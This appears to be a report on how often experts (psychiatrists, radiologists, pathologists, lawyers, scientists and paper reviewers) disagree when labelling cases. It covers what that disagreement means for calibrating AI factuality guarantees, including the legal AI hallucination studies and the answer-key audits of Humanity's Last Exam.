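Psychiatrists often work from separate conversations with a patient, whereas pathologists can look at the same slide. In field trials for DSM-5, the 2013 edition of the American manual of mental disorders, two clinicians each interviewed the same patient without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. The interviews were four hours to two weeks apart, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow, Clarke and colleagues, 2013) reports how far the clinicians agreed on 23 diagnoses at 11 academic centres.

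Kappa was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder (the manual's term for dementia), 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.46 for schizophrenia. It was 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder. For a proposed new diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression, it was almost exactly zero.

In the four adult clinics that studied major depression, between 19% and 37% of patients had it. At a rate of 30%, a kappa of 0.28 implies that two clinicians agree on about 70% of patients, but when one diagnoses major depression, the other does too only about half the time. For post-traumatic stress disorder, at the rates in the two veterans' clinics that studied it, the second clinician makes the same diagnosis about 80% of the time.

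Regier and colleagues attribute much of the low agreement to patients who meet the criteria for several disorders at once. One clinician might record depression, anxiety, alcohol use disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder, while another decides that post-traumatic stress disorder explains all the symptoms. The two agree on one diagnosis and disagree on three, even though the patient may have told them much the same thing.

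Agreement also depends on how clinicians interview patients. The clinicians in the trials used their normal interviews. *A pilot randomized trial comparing face-to-face and internet-based unified transdiagnostic treatment* cites studies in which a semi-structured interview, with set questions for each disorder, gave a kappa of about 0.69 for depressive disorders. Those studies had different patients, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the questions. Still, the criteria for major depression had not changed since the previous edition of the manual. That edition's trials used carefully selected patients and highly trained clinicians, and Regier and colleagues had expected lower agreement under ordinary conditions.

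Agreement also varied from centre to centre. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 at the University of Texas in San Antonio. For borderline personality disorder, it was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston. An estimate of label reliability based on one hospital could therefore be badly wrong for another.

No laboratory test can show which of two clinicians was right about depression. A second interview may reveal new information, and longer follow-up may help, but either produces another clinical judgement. The trials therefore measured how far clinicians agreed on a diagnosis (reliability), not whether the diagnosis was correct (validity).

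### Breast imaging and tuberculosis

Of these fields, radiology offers the best chance of a label that does not rest on opinion, because a biopsy or laboratory test often follows the scan. Radiologists' readings still differ a good deal. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) cites work on tuberculosis in which radiologists disagreed with colleagues 25% of the time and with their own earlier readings 20% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite disagreement rates of about 30% to 40% across radiological specialties.

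Some of these disagreements affect the patient's care. *Repeat Breast Ultrasound Demonstrates Utility with Added Cancer Detection* describes a study by Whorms and colleagues in which specialists at a cancer centre re-read breast images from other hospitals. The specialists disagreed with the original reading in 16% of cases. The second reading changed the patient's care in 7% of all cases and led to the discovery of further cancers in 4%. In that 4%, doctors could establish which reading was right.

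A biopsy can't settle every case, however. In *An NLP-Driven Framework for Automated Radiology–Pathology Concordance Assessment in Breast Biopsy*, the tissue result fitted the imaging in 92.3% of 766 biopsies and truly conflicted with it in 1.7%. The other 6.0% were lesions of uncertain malignant potential, a group that includes atypical ductal hyperplasia, a form of atypia. For these patients, resolving the radiologist's doubt depends on pathologists, who would match an expert panel on atypia only about half the time.

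Patients usually have a biopsy because something on the scan looked suspicious. A company that calibrated only on biopsy-confirmed cases would have excellent labels for an unrepresentative set of patients, and the 90% guarantee would not carry over to everyone who has a scan.

### Predicting disagreement on eye scans

If a computer could predict which cases will divide doctors, a company could reserve its experts' time for those cases. Raghu and colleagues tried to predict disagreement over photographs of the retina, which doctors use to look for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Doctors grade each photograph from 1 (no disease) to 5 (the most advanced form), and a grade of 3 or more means the patient should see a specialist. Most photographs in the main dataset had only one to three grades each. On more than 20% of the photographs, the doctors disagreed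 about whether the patient needed a specialist.

Raghu and colleagues measured disagreement as the probability that two grades drawn at random from a photograph's label distribution differ, which is one minus the sum of each grade's squared share. For a panel that splits three to two, this is 1 − (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.48. The usual way to predict disagreement is to train a model to predict the grades and treat a spread-out prediction as a sign of disagreement. Raghu and colleagues compared this with their proposal, which was to train a model directly on the disagreement score.

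The usual way to estimate disagreement, from a model's uncertainty about the diagnosis, is provably biased when doctors know things that the model does not. Suppose a photograph is equally likely to come from either of two kinds of patient. Doctors, who also see the medical history, unanimously call one kind healthy and the other diseased. A model that sees only the photograph will predict "half healthy, half diseased", which looks like the greatest possible disagreement. A model trained directly on disagreement can learn that doctors are unanimous about such photographs. Likewise, in a factuality system, an AI model's uncertainty about an answer does not show that experts are divided on it.

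In the experiment, the direct method did slightly better. Given one photograph with high disagreement and one with low disagreement, it ranked them correctly 78.1% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the best version of the usual method.

Raghu and colleagues also had a smaller set of photographs with much better labels. Most of these photographs had more than ten grades from individual doctors, mainly specialists, and each had a final grade that three doctors reached through discussion. The direct method ranked the photographs by how far the individual grades lay from the final one. Its ranking was about as accurate as one based on five doctors' grades, while the usual method's ranking was about as accurate as one based on four.

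The final grade is still a judgement, not the result of a separate test, and it can hide how much the doctors disagreed. Raghu and colleagues show two photographs that both received a final grade of 1. The individual grades for one were all 1, while those for the other varied widely.

Prediction has so far worked much less well for written answers. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict where doctors disagreed in HealthBench from features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. They ranked pairs of cases correctly 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A numerical representation of the whole text did no better than guessing. Retinal photographs are standardised and graded on a fixed scale, whereas a health answer can be borderline in many ways. A company calibrating a system for text will probably have to find contested cases by asking people.

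### How many raters, and for which cases

Two raters per case are enough to estimate how often doctors disagree overall. They are not enough to show which cases are contested. If 30% of all qualified doctors would reject an answer, two doctors chosen at random will still agree with each other 58% of the time, and the answer will look undisputed. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen panel is unanimous, for different panel sizes and different shares of dissent in the profession:

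| Share who dissent | 2 raters | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% | 33% | 11% |
| 30% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 3% |
| 40% | 52% | 28% | 9% | 1% |

For the same reason, the share of cases with a split rises with the size of the panel even when the doctors are no more divided. *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm* describes three pathologists who scored 199 lung tumours for a protein that helps to guide treatment. Any two agreed 75% of the time, but all three agreed on only 62% of the tumours. With yes-or-no labels and three raters, the share of cases with a split is always one and a half times the rate at which pairs disagree. If every HealthBench case had three graders, the 22.5% would become about a third. Disagreement rates can be compared between studies only if they are measured between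 pairs.

How many raters a case needs depends on what the label is for. If the company wants a voted label, three raters will always produce one for a yes-or-no question, but it may be wrong. Even with five raters, if 60% of heart specialists would accept the blood-thinner answer, a panel will reject it by majority about 32% of the time. If the company wants a label distribution, five raters give only a rough estimate, since a three-to-two vote is statistically compatible with anything from about 15% to 95% support in the profession. Ten raters would be a sensible minimum for cases known to be contested.

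Having ten doctors rate every case would be a poor use of most budgets. A company that can collect 2,000 judgements could have two doctors rate each of 1,000 cases, or ten rate each of 200. Using only 200 cases would roughly double the uncertainty in the system's long-run coverage, from about 2 percentage points either side of 90% to about 4. It makes more sense to start with two doctors per case and add more where they are likely to change the label.

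Elmore and colleagues tested rules of this kind on the biopsy readings. When they simulated a second pathologist for every slide, with a third to break ties, the share of diagnoses that differed from the experts' fell from 24.7% to 18.1%. Agreement between two such procedures was 79.3%, compared with 70.4% between two single readers. Asking for a second opinion only when the first pathologist wanted one or the laboratory's policy required it lowered the share almost as much, to 19.2%. Many American laboratories require a second opinion for invasive cancer, on which pathologists already agree, but restricting second opinions to those cases made no significant difference.

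Experience also mattered. When all the readers were pathologists who saw at least ten breast biopsies a week, two readers and a tie-break lowered the rate to 14.3%. Part of that gain could come from habits that busy breast pathologists share with the expert panel. For atypia, 55.9% of the simulated readings needed a third pathologist, and no rule brought the share that differed from the experts below 34%. Adding raters will measure the disagreement about atypia more accurately but will not remove it.

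A rater's doubt helps predict disagreement, but many disagreements occur where raters are confident. Pathologists in B-Path differed from the experts on 37% of the readings for which they wanted a second opinion and on 18% of the rest. But they wanted no second opinion on most slides, so those confident readings account for nearly half of all the differences. A company that sends only doubtful or split cases to a larger panel will therefore miss many contested ones. It should also send a random sample of the cases on which its first two raters confidently agreed, perhaps one in ten, to estimate how much disagreement it missed in the first round.

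The HealthBench results suggest assigning extra raters to middling AI health answers before clearly good or bad ones. Extra raters help less when a question lacks context, because ten doctors who each imagine a different patient will give different labels even if their medical opinions are similar. It takes less work to add the patient's age, history and medicines to the question first, and then check whether two doctors still disagree.

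## Measuring how far lawyers and scientists disagree

A biopsy sometimes shows which of two radiologists was right about a scan, but lawyers have no equivalent test. Anyone can look up the answers to some legal questions, such as whether a court case exists, but others, such as whether an argument is sound, can divide lawyers for decades. A legal factuality guarantee can cover either kind of question, and sellers haven't always made clear which they meant.

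### What "hallucination-free" means

In 2023 LexisNexis, one of the two companies that dominate American legal research, advertised an AI tool with "linked hallucination-free legal citations". In AI, a hallucination is false information that a system makes up. At its rival Thomson Reuters, one executive seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another used it for any response that sounds plausible but is completely false.

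Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such promises in *Hallucination-Free?* with 202 legal questions. They registered the questions before testing any tool, so they couldn't pick the ones that gave striking results. In spring 2024 they put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and GPT-4. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the point. They counted refusals as incomplete, along with correct answers that had no citations for their key claims.

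Whether an answer counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it linked to a real case that another judge had decided. That answer is hallucination-free if only invented cases count as hallucinations. The researchers point out that a tool that answers every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling on school segregation, would also be hallucination-free by that definition.

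By their broader definition, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's tool on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on somewhat more than one in six, about the same as Lexis+ AI. But it answered only about 19% of the questions accurately and left 62% incomplete, while Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately. Under a guarantee that counts an empty answer as correct, as Mohri and Hashimoto's does, these two tools would score about equally, at a little over 80%. The products have changed since 2024, but a buyer still needs to ask how a seller counts refusals.

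Three people with legal training shared the labelling. To check their labels, a fourth labelled a random sample of 48 answers, using only the written criteria and without talking to the others. The labels matched on 41 of the 48 answers (85.4%), and kappa was 0.77. With so few answers, the true rate of agreement could be from about 73% to 93%. Even so, kappa was about twice as high as for the HealthBench physicians.

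Several features of the task made agreement easier. Some questions tested only recall, such as who wrote a particular opinion, and others came from bar exam preparation material and had settled answers. The criteria also counted partly correct answers as correct, which removed a difficult judgement. So the kappa of 0.77 is good evidence that other lawyers could apply this definition of a hallucination. It doesn't show that they would choose this definition, and the two Thomson Reuters executives evidently didn't choose the same one.

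### Checking that a case supports a claim

A database search catches most invented cases, but not real cases that a lawyer or an AI tool cites for something they do not establish. To create such errors, Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs and either swapped in a different case or changed only the page number within the same case. Fourteen configurations of AI models then judged whether each citation supported the text.

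The models caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in the court opinions and 52% to 83% in the briefs. They tended to accept a wrong page because it was on the right topic. These models are from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but the result is a warning for any company that uses a model to label its calibration claims.

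Verma also had three legal analysts judge a small sample. All three agreed on nine of ten shared citations from the court opinions and on eight of ten from the briefs. Yet kappa for the briefs was −0.07. These figures are possible only if the eight unanimous verdicts were all the same and a single analyst dissented from that verdict on each of the other two citations. We therefore can't learn from the briefs how well the analysts agree on the opposite verdict, because no citation received it from a majority. For the court opinions, where the verdicts were mixed, the same arithmetic gives an encouraging kappa of about 0.85, though from only ten citations.

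### The same annotators on easy and hard concepts

Comparing agreement between studies is risky because the annotators, their training and the documents all differ. Koref, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, provide a better comparison, since their annotators answered several questions about the same texts. Four law students read 272 decisions of the two Czech supreme courts and marked which of eight types of argument each paragraph contained. At least two students read each decision, after several weeks of training. Agreement, measured by a version of Krippendorff's alpha in each of two parts of the work, depended heavily on the type of argument:

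| The paragraph argues from | First part | Second part | Paragraphs with this argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier cases | 0.95 | 0.94 | 707 |
| Legal scholarship | 0.94 | 0.90 | 68 |
| The purpose of the law | 0.63 | 0.65 | 315 |
| The wording of the law | 0.54 | 0.28 | 108 |
| Practical consequences | 0.20 | 0.21 | 138 |

The low figures may reflect how hard some types of argument are to recognize. A reference to an earlier case or a legal commentary is visible on the page, but to find an argument from practical consequences, the reader must decide whether a judge is arguing from those consequences or describing them for some other reason. Rarity can't explain the low figures, because arguments from scholarship are the rarest in the table and the students agreed on them almost perfectly.

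Koref and colleagues rewrote definitions, added examples, merged labels and drew flowcharts to fix the weak categories, but agreement on them rose only modestly. Most of the remaining disagreements were cases with good grounds for either label. The team concluded that the problem was mainly the concepts themselves, which lawyers understand well enough in theory but can't apply consistently to real decisions.

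Better instructions sometimes increase agreement. For *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2023), four senior law students classified paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions. They decided whether each paragraph interpreted a statute mechanically, as a fixed rule ("formal"), interpreted it in light of its social and economic effects ("grand"), or did neither. They met weekly to discuss the paragraphs they disagreed on. Agreement rose after the team introduced a chart that broke the decision into simpler questions, and alpha eventually reached 0.63.

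Some of that improvement may come from habits the four students picked up from one another. A second team with its own chart could also reach 0.63 agreement among its members and still disagree with the first team. A company that trains its annotators together should therefore leave one or two out of the training, give them only the written instructions, and measure how well the others agree with them, as Magesh and colleagues did.

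### Rules that a court applied without naming them

French judges sometimes apply an article of the Civil Code without citing its number. A lawyer searching by number will miss these decisions, so a tool that finds them would be valuable. Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, built a test for such tools from 182,155 decisions of first-instance civil courts. A retrieval program paired passages with articles they resembled, which gave 40,566 candidate pairs. OpenAI's o3 model, instructed to answer no when in doubt, accepted 4,206 of them. One of the legally trained researchers then chose 1,015 of the accepted pairs, covering 418 articles.

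Two annotators with training in French civil law decided independently whether the court had really applied the article in each pair:

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: yes** | 425 | 83 |
| **First annotator: no** | 256 | 251 |

The two annotators agreed on 676 pairs, or 66.6%, and kappa was 0.33. The second was more lenient and accepted 67% of the pairs, while the first accepted 50%. Even if the second annotator had accepted everything the first did, that difference would have produced 173 disagreements. The other 166 arose because each annotator accepted some pairs that the other rejected. Differences in strictness therefore account for about half of the disagreement, whereas they explained very little of the variation among the HealthBench physicians.

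A third annotator settled the 339 disputed pairs and rejected 314 of them. This person was stricter than either colleague, rejecting 94% of the pairs that only the second annotator had accepted and 89% of those that only the first had. As a result, the first two annotators had disagreed on 56% of the pairs with a final "no" label, compared with 6% of those with a final "yes". The "no" labels determine the threshold in a factuality guarantee. The third annotator did not label the 425 pairs that both colleagues had accepted, and might well have rejected some of them.

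In 43% of the disputes, the third annotator decided that the passage only described facts or repeated what a party had claimed. Other disputes were about which body of law applied. In one case, a court held that a copy of a credit offer was only "a beginning of proof in writing", a phrase from article 1361 of the Civil Code. The second annotator thought the court was applying that article. The first disagreed because consumer credit has its own code with its own rules of proof, and the third sided with the first. Floro and colleagues connect such disputes with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's idea that rules have a settled core and an uncertain edge, but they say their data can't prove that the law itself is ambiguous in these cases.

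They then tested AI models on the same pairs. The best combination of models labelled 77% of the pairs correctly and wrongly accepted 66. It wrongly accepted 14.3% of the disputed pairs whose final label was "no" and 8.4% of the undisputed ones, so these errors were 1.7 times as common where the annotators had split. The difference was also statistically significant for seven of the nine individual models. Disputed pairs accounted for two-thirds of the false acceptances (45) but only a third of the dataset. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because a false acceptance is possible only where the final label is "no", and more than half of those pairs were disputed. The models also wrongly rejected pairs more often when the annotators had split, but only 25 disputed pairs had a final "yes", too few for a firm conclusion.

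The models were also no less confident on the disputed pairs. Their confidence matched their accuracy fairly well where the annotators agreed, with an average gap of 0.15, but the gap was about twice as large (0.30) where the annotators disagreed. A conformal filter ranks claims by confidence scores like these, so the errors it permits may fall disproportionately on the questions that divide lawyers.

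As with the breast biopsies, the level of agreement depends on how the researchers chose the cases. To check o3, the same annotators labelled 100 pairs that the model had rejected, and the first two agreed on 98 of them. If the annotators had labelled the whole pool of candidates without o3 screening it first, they would have agreed on about 95%, though this estimate is rough because neither sample was random. But a lawyer using the tool would mainly see pairs that a model had accepted, where agreement is much lower.

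### Grading meaning and reviewing contracts

Agreement was lowest in a study of insurance contracts. In *JUDGEBERT*, Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 simplify 297 extracts from French-language insurance forms used in Quebec. Five law students then scored each simplification from 1 to 10 on how well it kept the legal meaning. They gave the same score only 26% of the time, and alpha was 0.10. When the same students sorted the extracts into 18 kinds of clause, such as exclusions, they agreed 60% of the time, and alpha was 0.55.

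Some of the disagreement about meaning probably comes from the scale. Each student first chose a band (7–10 for accurate, 2–6 for imprecise, 1 for plainly wrong) and then took one point off the top of the band for every legal error. Two students who found the same two errors could therefore give the same simplification an 8 and a 4, if one considered it broadly accurate and the other imprecise. The students also saw each extract without the rest of the contract, which might have settled some of their doubts.

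The scale is only part of the explanation, because two of the five students were consistently stricter than the other three and more often gave the lowest score. Beauchemin and colleagues averaged the five scores to get the final label. If three students give a 10 and two give a 1, the average is 6.4, which means "imprecise", even though none of the five chose that label. A majority vote would label the simplification perfect and ignore the two students who thought it plainly wrong.

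More experienced lawyers don't necessarily agree more with each other. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which several groups checked ten procurement contracts against a list of standards. Agreement was 0.72 among senior lawyers, 0.77 among junior lawyers and a perfect 1 among outsourced contract reviewers. The senior lawyers' majority view was the answer key for everyone else, so an AI model that scored well had matched the majority of a group whose members often disagreed.

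The figures of 0.72 and 0.77 are values of Cronbach's alpha, not kappas. Alpha measures how far the raters' scores rise and fall together, and it increases with the number of raters even if any two agree no better than before. When each pair of raters has a correlation of 0.5, for example, alpha is 0.67 for two raters and 0.83 for five. This may partly explain why alpha was 0.92 for all the groups combined, higher than for the senior or the junior lawyers alone. The study covers only ten contracts, so the small gap between senior and junior lawyers could easily be chance. Its researchers work for Onit, a company that sells legal software.

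The legal studies together cover a wide range of agreement:

| Question for the annotators | Study | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Does this paragraph argue from earlier cases? | Koref and colleagues | alpha 0.94–0.95 |
| Is this answer accurate, incomplete or hallucinated? | Magesh and colleagues | 85%, kappa 0.77 |
| Does the citation support the proposition? | Verma | unanimous on 17 of 20 |
| Is the reasoning formal, grand or neither? | Thalken and colleagues | alpha 0.63 |
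| What kind of insurance clause is this? | Beauchemin and colleagues | 60%, alpha 0.55 |
| Does the court apply this article without naming it? | Floro and colleagues | 67%, kappa 0.33 |
| Does this paragraph argue from practical consequences? | Koref and colleagues | alpha 0.20–0.21 |
| Does the simplification keep the legal meaning? | Beauchemin and colleagues | 26%, alpha 0.10 |

The coefficients differ, so small gaps between the rows mean little, but it is fairly clear that lawyers agree more when they can look up the answer than when it depends partly on their own judgment. A lawyer can confirm that a case exists by checking a database. To confirm that it supports a proposition, the lawyer must read the case and decide what it established. To judge whether an argument is sound, the lawyer must also decide how much weight the case deserves against conflicting cases.

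None of these studies asked lawyers to judge soundness, and agreement on it wouldn't necessarily be lower than on the questions in the lower rows. Annotators in the Czech study reached a kappa of 0.65 when judging whether each decision was formalistic as a whole, even though they agreed poorly on some of the argument types that bear on that judgement. People can apparently agree on an overall verdict while disagreeing about the parts. A company that wants to guarantee the soundness of legal arguments would therefore have to measure agreement on soundness directly.

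### Answer keys that other scientists dispute

Many scientific questions have an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but people write the answer keys and can make mistakes. Other experts have found a lot wrong with one of the best-known keys.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that specialists wrote to test AI models. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for scientific research, audited the chemistry and biology questions without images. It estimated that 29% of them (plus or minus 3.7 percentage points) had answers that directly conflicted with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the audit combined human reviewers with AI analysis, and FutureHouse then released a smaller set of vetted questions.

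An answer key can conflict with published research without being wrong. In one of FutureHouse's examples, the question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the key's answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid and probably reactive, and that measurements of the Earth's noble gases don't include it. The two sides could agree on every measurement and still disagree about the answer, because they differ on what counts as a noble gas and as part of the Earth. Other disputed answers are false, and a chemist could show this with a reference or an experiment.

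The exam's organisers replied with their own audit, which estimated expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole exam and 18% for a health-focused subset. Counting a question as disputed if even one expert dissented raised the 18% to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Much of the apparent conflict between the two audits may therefore come from the rule for counting disputes. Neither rule is wrong, but a company that reports its answer key's error rate should state which one it used.

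Some of the errors come from how the organisers built the exam. They did not expect reviewers to verify a solution that would take more than five minutes to check. They also kept only questions that the AI models of the time had failed, which raises the share of wrong answer keys. Suppose that 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong key, and that the models correctly answer 80% of the others. The models will fail nearly every question with a wrong key, because to pass they would have to make the same mistake as its author. Out of 100 submitted questions, about 5 with wrong keys and 19 with right ones remain, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. Any company that collects its system's apparent errors for calibration will have the same problem.

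In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam. Outside experts checked each question and answer, several AI models attempted each question eight times, and a team of in-house experts made the final decision. The in-house experts approved 668 questions unchanged. For questions with repairable faults, two independent teams proposed corrections and the in-house experts chose or combined them, which added 1,143 corrected questions. Some corrections only fixed notation that changed a question's meaning, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers.

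Zhai and colleagues could not settle the remaining 689 questions, more than a quarter of the exam. For some, experts still disagreed. Others required non-standard assumptions, an authoritative outside source, or knowledge that the team lacked, or came from fields with "weak verification boundaries or subjective conventions". The team published each question with the reason for the uncertainty and the expertise needed to resolve it, rather than deleting it or forcing a label on it. A company could do the same with its calibration set to learn how much of its 90% guarantee depends on questions that nobody has settled.

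Eight AI models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original question or answer had been wrong. The experts had seen AI models' answers while making their decisions, so the higher scores are not fully independent proof that the corrections are right. They do suggest that many of the models' apparent errors were errors in the answer key. Such answer-key errors can raise the threshold in a factuality guarantee, just as disputed labels can.

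### Whether a paper is good enough

Scientists also disagree about merit, and would do so even with a perfect set of facts. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which has twice sent a sample of its submitted papers to two separate committees.

In 2014 the organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had both committees decide on 166 papers. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, so two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on only about 39%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Kappa was about 0.33, the same as for the two annotators of the French court decisions. Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers in 2021, when the number of submissions had grown more than fivefold. The committees disagreed on 23%,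 and again about half of the accepted papers would have been different with another committee.

The reviewers had to decide whether a paper was new, clear and important enough for a limited number of places, and they rarely disagreed about what an experiment had found. When many papers are of middling quality, a committee will choose differently among them each time. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in the reviewers' scores was subjective. Seven years later, they found that the scores correlated with citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones. They concluded that the committees had been good at spotting weak papers and poor at picking out the best. Citations are an imperfect measure of merit, since they also reflect fashion and the fame of the researchers.

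A sentence from an AI system can mix the two kinds of dispute. "Trials show that this patient should take a blood thinner" contains a factual claim about what the trials found and a judgement that the benefit is worth the risk of bleeding. If three of five specialists reject the sentence, the company can't tell whether they found an error or weighed the risks differently. It will learn more if it asks them separately what the trials found and whether this patient should take the drug.

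### Authority in law and evidence in science

A court ruling can settle a question that lawyers have disputed for years. In 2022 the US Supreme Court overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, ending its "undue burden" test for laws that restrict abortion. A panel that marked "courts apply the undue burden test" as correct in May 2022 would have been right. By July the same label was wrong, although nobody had discovered anything new. When Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI two years later, it still gave the old test as current law.

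The answer to a legal question can also depend on which court has authority. A full federal appeals court can overrule a panel of its own judges, and in one error, Westlaw's tool attributed to the full court a view that the full court had rejected. Two appeals courts can give opposite answers to the same question, each binding in its own part of the country. Lawyers who seem to disagree about such a question may only have different courts in mind. If so, they will agree once the question specifies the court and the date. But courts leave many questions open, and Magesh and colleagues note that there may be no document that answers a novel question. Until a court rules, a lawyer's label on such a question is partly a prediction of the ruling.

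Scientists have no court to settle their disagreements. The third annotator in the French study and the in-house experts who reviewed Humanity's Last Exam could choose a final label, but their choice didn't make it true. New evidence may show that the minority was right, but it may take decades or never arrive.

A single ruling can reverse the correct label on every calibration example that relies on the old law, and the calibration examples are then no longer exchangeable with new questions. A company therefore needs to record the court and date behind each legal label, so that it can find and relabel the affected examples on the day of the ruling. An unsettled scientific question may never be resolved on a particular day, so the company has to decide how to calibrate while the experts still disagree.

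## Deciding whether a disagreement hides one right answer

When three heart specialists accept the blood-thinner answer and two reject it, either group may be mistaken, or the question may have no single right answer. The vote is the same in each case, but the right way to calibrate is different, so a company needs to know why its experts disagree before it chooses a calibration method.

### Four sources of disagreement

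The simplest source of disagreement is an oversight. Two annotators marked the same texts for *ClimateCause* (2026), a collection of cause-and-effect statements from climate reports. Sometimes one annotator missed a relation very similar to others that annotator had already marked. The researchers attributed this to the mental load of the task and added the missing relation.

Annotators also disagree when one of them lacks information. Some relations in the climate reports were implied by abbreviations, and an annotator who didn't know an abbreviation couldn't mark the relation. Looking it up resolved the disagreement. Information can also be missing from the question. The HealthBench physicians disagreed about twice as often when a question lacked context.

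Unclear instructions or concepts are harder to fix. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) describe a sentence about patients with severe kidney failure who develop a fibrous disease after receiving gadolinium, a contrast agent for scans. When annotators had to name the relation between the drug and the disease, some chose "cause" and others chose "side effect". By the official definitions, a cause is enough to produce the disease, while a side effect is only a possible result. The sentence fits either label, and most experts couldn't tell which it expressed.

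Finally, a question may have no settled answer. Two heart specialists who have overlooked nothing could agree on an elderly patient's chances of a stroke and of serious bleeding, and still disagree about whether to prescribe a blood thinner, because one of them thinks causing a bleed is worse than failing to prevent a stroke.

Disagreement is resolvable if more information, clearer instructions or discussion would remove it. Its causes include slips, missing information and some unclear concepts, and one disagreement can have several of these causes. In *Argumentation in Waltz's "Emerging Structure of International Politics"* (2024), two political scientists labelled the segments of a well-known article and disagreed about the type of content in 25% of them, or about 15% if only the main categories count. One repeated error was labelling theory as data, which they attributed both to oversight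 and to instructions that had changed several times. They later agreed on every disputed segment without a third expert.

### Asking again and adding context

A company can start by having the same person label the same case twice, far enough apart that they forget the first label. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish three kinds of unwanted variation in their 2021 book *Noise*, and *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, defines them briefly. Occasion noise is one person's inconsistency, such as a radiologist reading the same mammogram differently on different days. Level noise is a difference between people's averages, such as one judge sentencing more harshly than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases.

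Having both sides label the same case again reveals occasion noise, which is when a person judges the same case differently at different times. If both sides repeat their labels, the disagreement is stable. Their labels on other cases will then show whether one side is stricter on everything or only on cases like this. In the French citation study, differences in strictness accounted for about half of the disputes.

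But careful annotators can be inconsistent too. The pathologists in the breast biopsy study usually repeated their own diagnosis of invasive cancer, but repeated a diagnosis of atypia only about half the time. Since they were careful enough to be consistent about cancer, much of their inconsistency about atypia must come from how close those biopsies are to a boundary between diagnoses. A company should compare how consistent each annotator is on disputed cases with how consistent they are on clear ones.

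Calling disagreement "noise" also implies that the judgements ought to be identical. That is reasonable when an insurer's underwriters quote different prices for the same policy, but less obviously so when two specialists weigh the risk of a bleed against the risk of a stroke differently. The specialists' disagreement would still count as pattern noise.

Supplying missing information and seeing whether the disagreement disappears is an easy way to test whether the missing information caused it. The best evidence comes from sleep medicine, where technologists assign each 30-second window of a night's recording of brain waves and other signals to one of five stages. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) found in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* that technologists disagreed more often when they had scaled the signals differently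 on their screens. Once they could see one another's reasons, the difference in scaling had no detectable effect on whether they settled the case. In an earlier face-to-face session, changing the display sometimes ended a dispute without further argument.

More context won't resolve a disagreement between two people who already have the same facts, so *Judgment Sieve* (2023) uses different remedies for ambiguity and for disagreement, including discussion. Its researchers used a simple form of discussion and warn that one designed for the task might work better.

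### What discussion can and can't show

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues recruited 316 online workers for two tasks. Some decided whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place, and others decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic. The researchers formed groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two. After a written discussion, each member privately chose a label or marked the case "irresolvable".

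The reasons workers gave for a disagreement helped predict whether they would settle it. When everyone in a group blamed a fuzzy definition, the odds of settling the case were about a quarter as high as when nobody did. The odds were similarly low when everyone blamed contradictory evidence, and about a ninth as high when everyone considered the case subjective. On sentences with a known answer, discussion made workers more accurate. Rethinking alone or merely seeing the other votes made no detectable difference, but those two comparison groups were small, with 24 and 26 people.

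A disagreement doesn't necessarily have one right answer just because people can settle it. People can agree on whether a review is sarcastic, for example, without there being a fact that makes them right. The sarcasm groups were no less likely to settle their cases than the groups with the factual task, once the analysis allowed for the reasons they gave.

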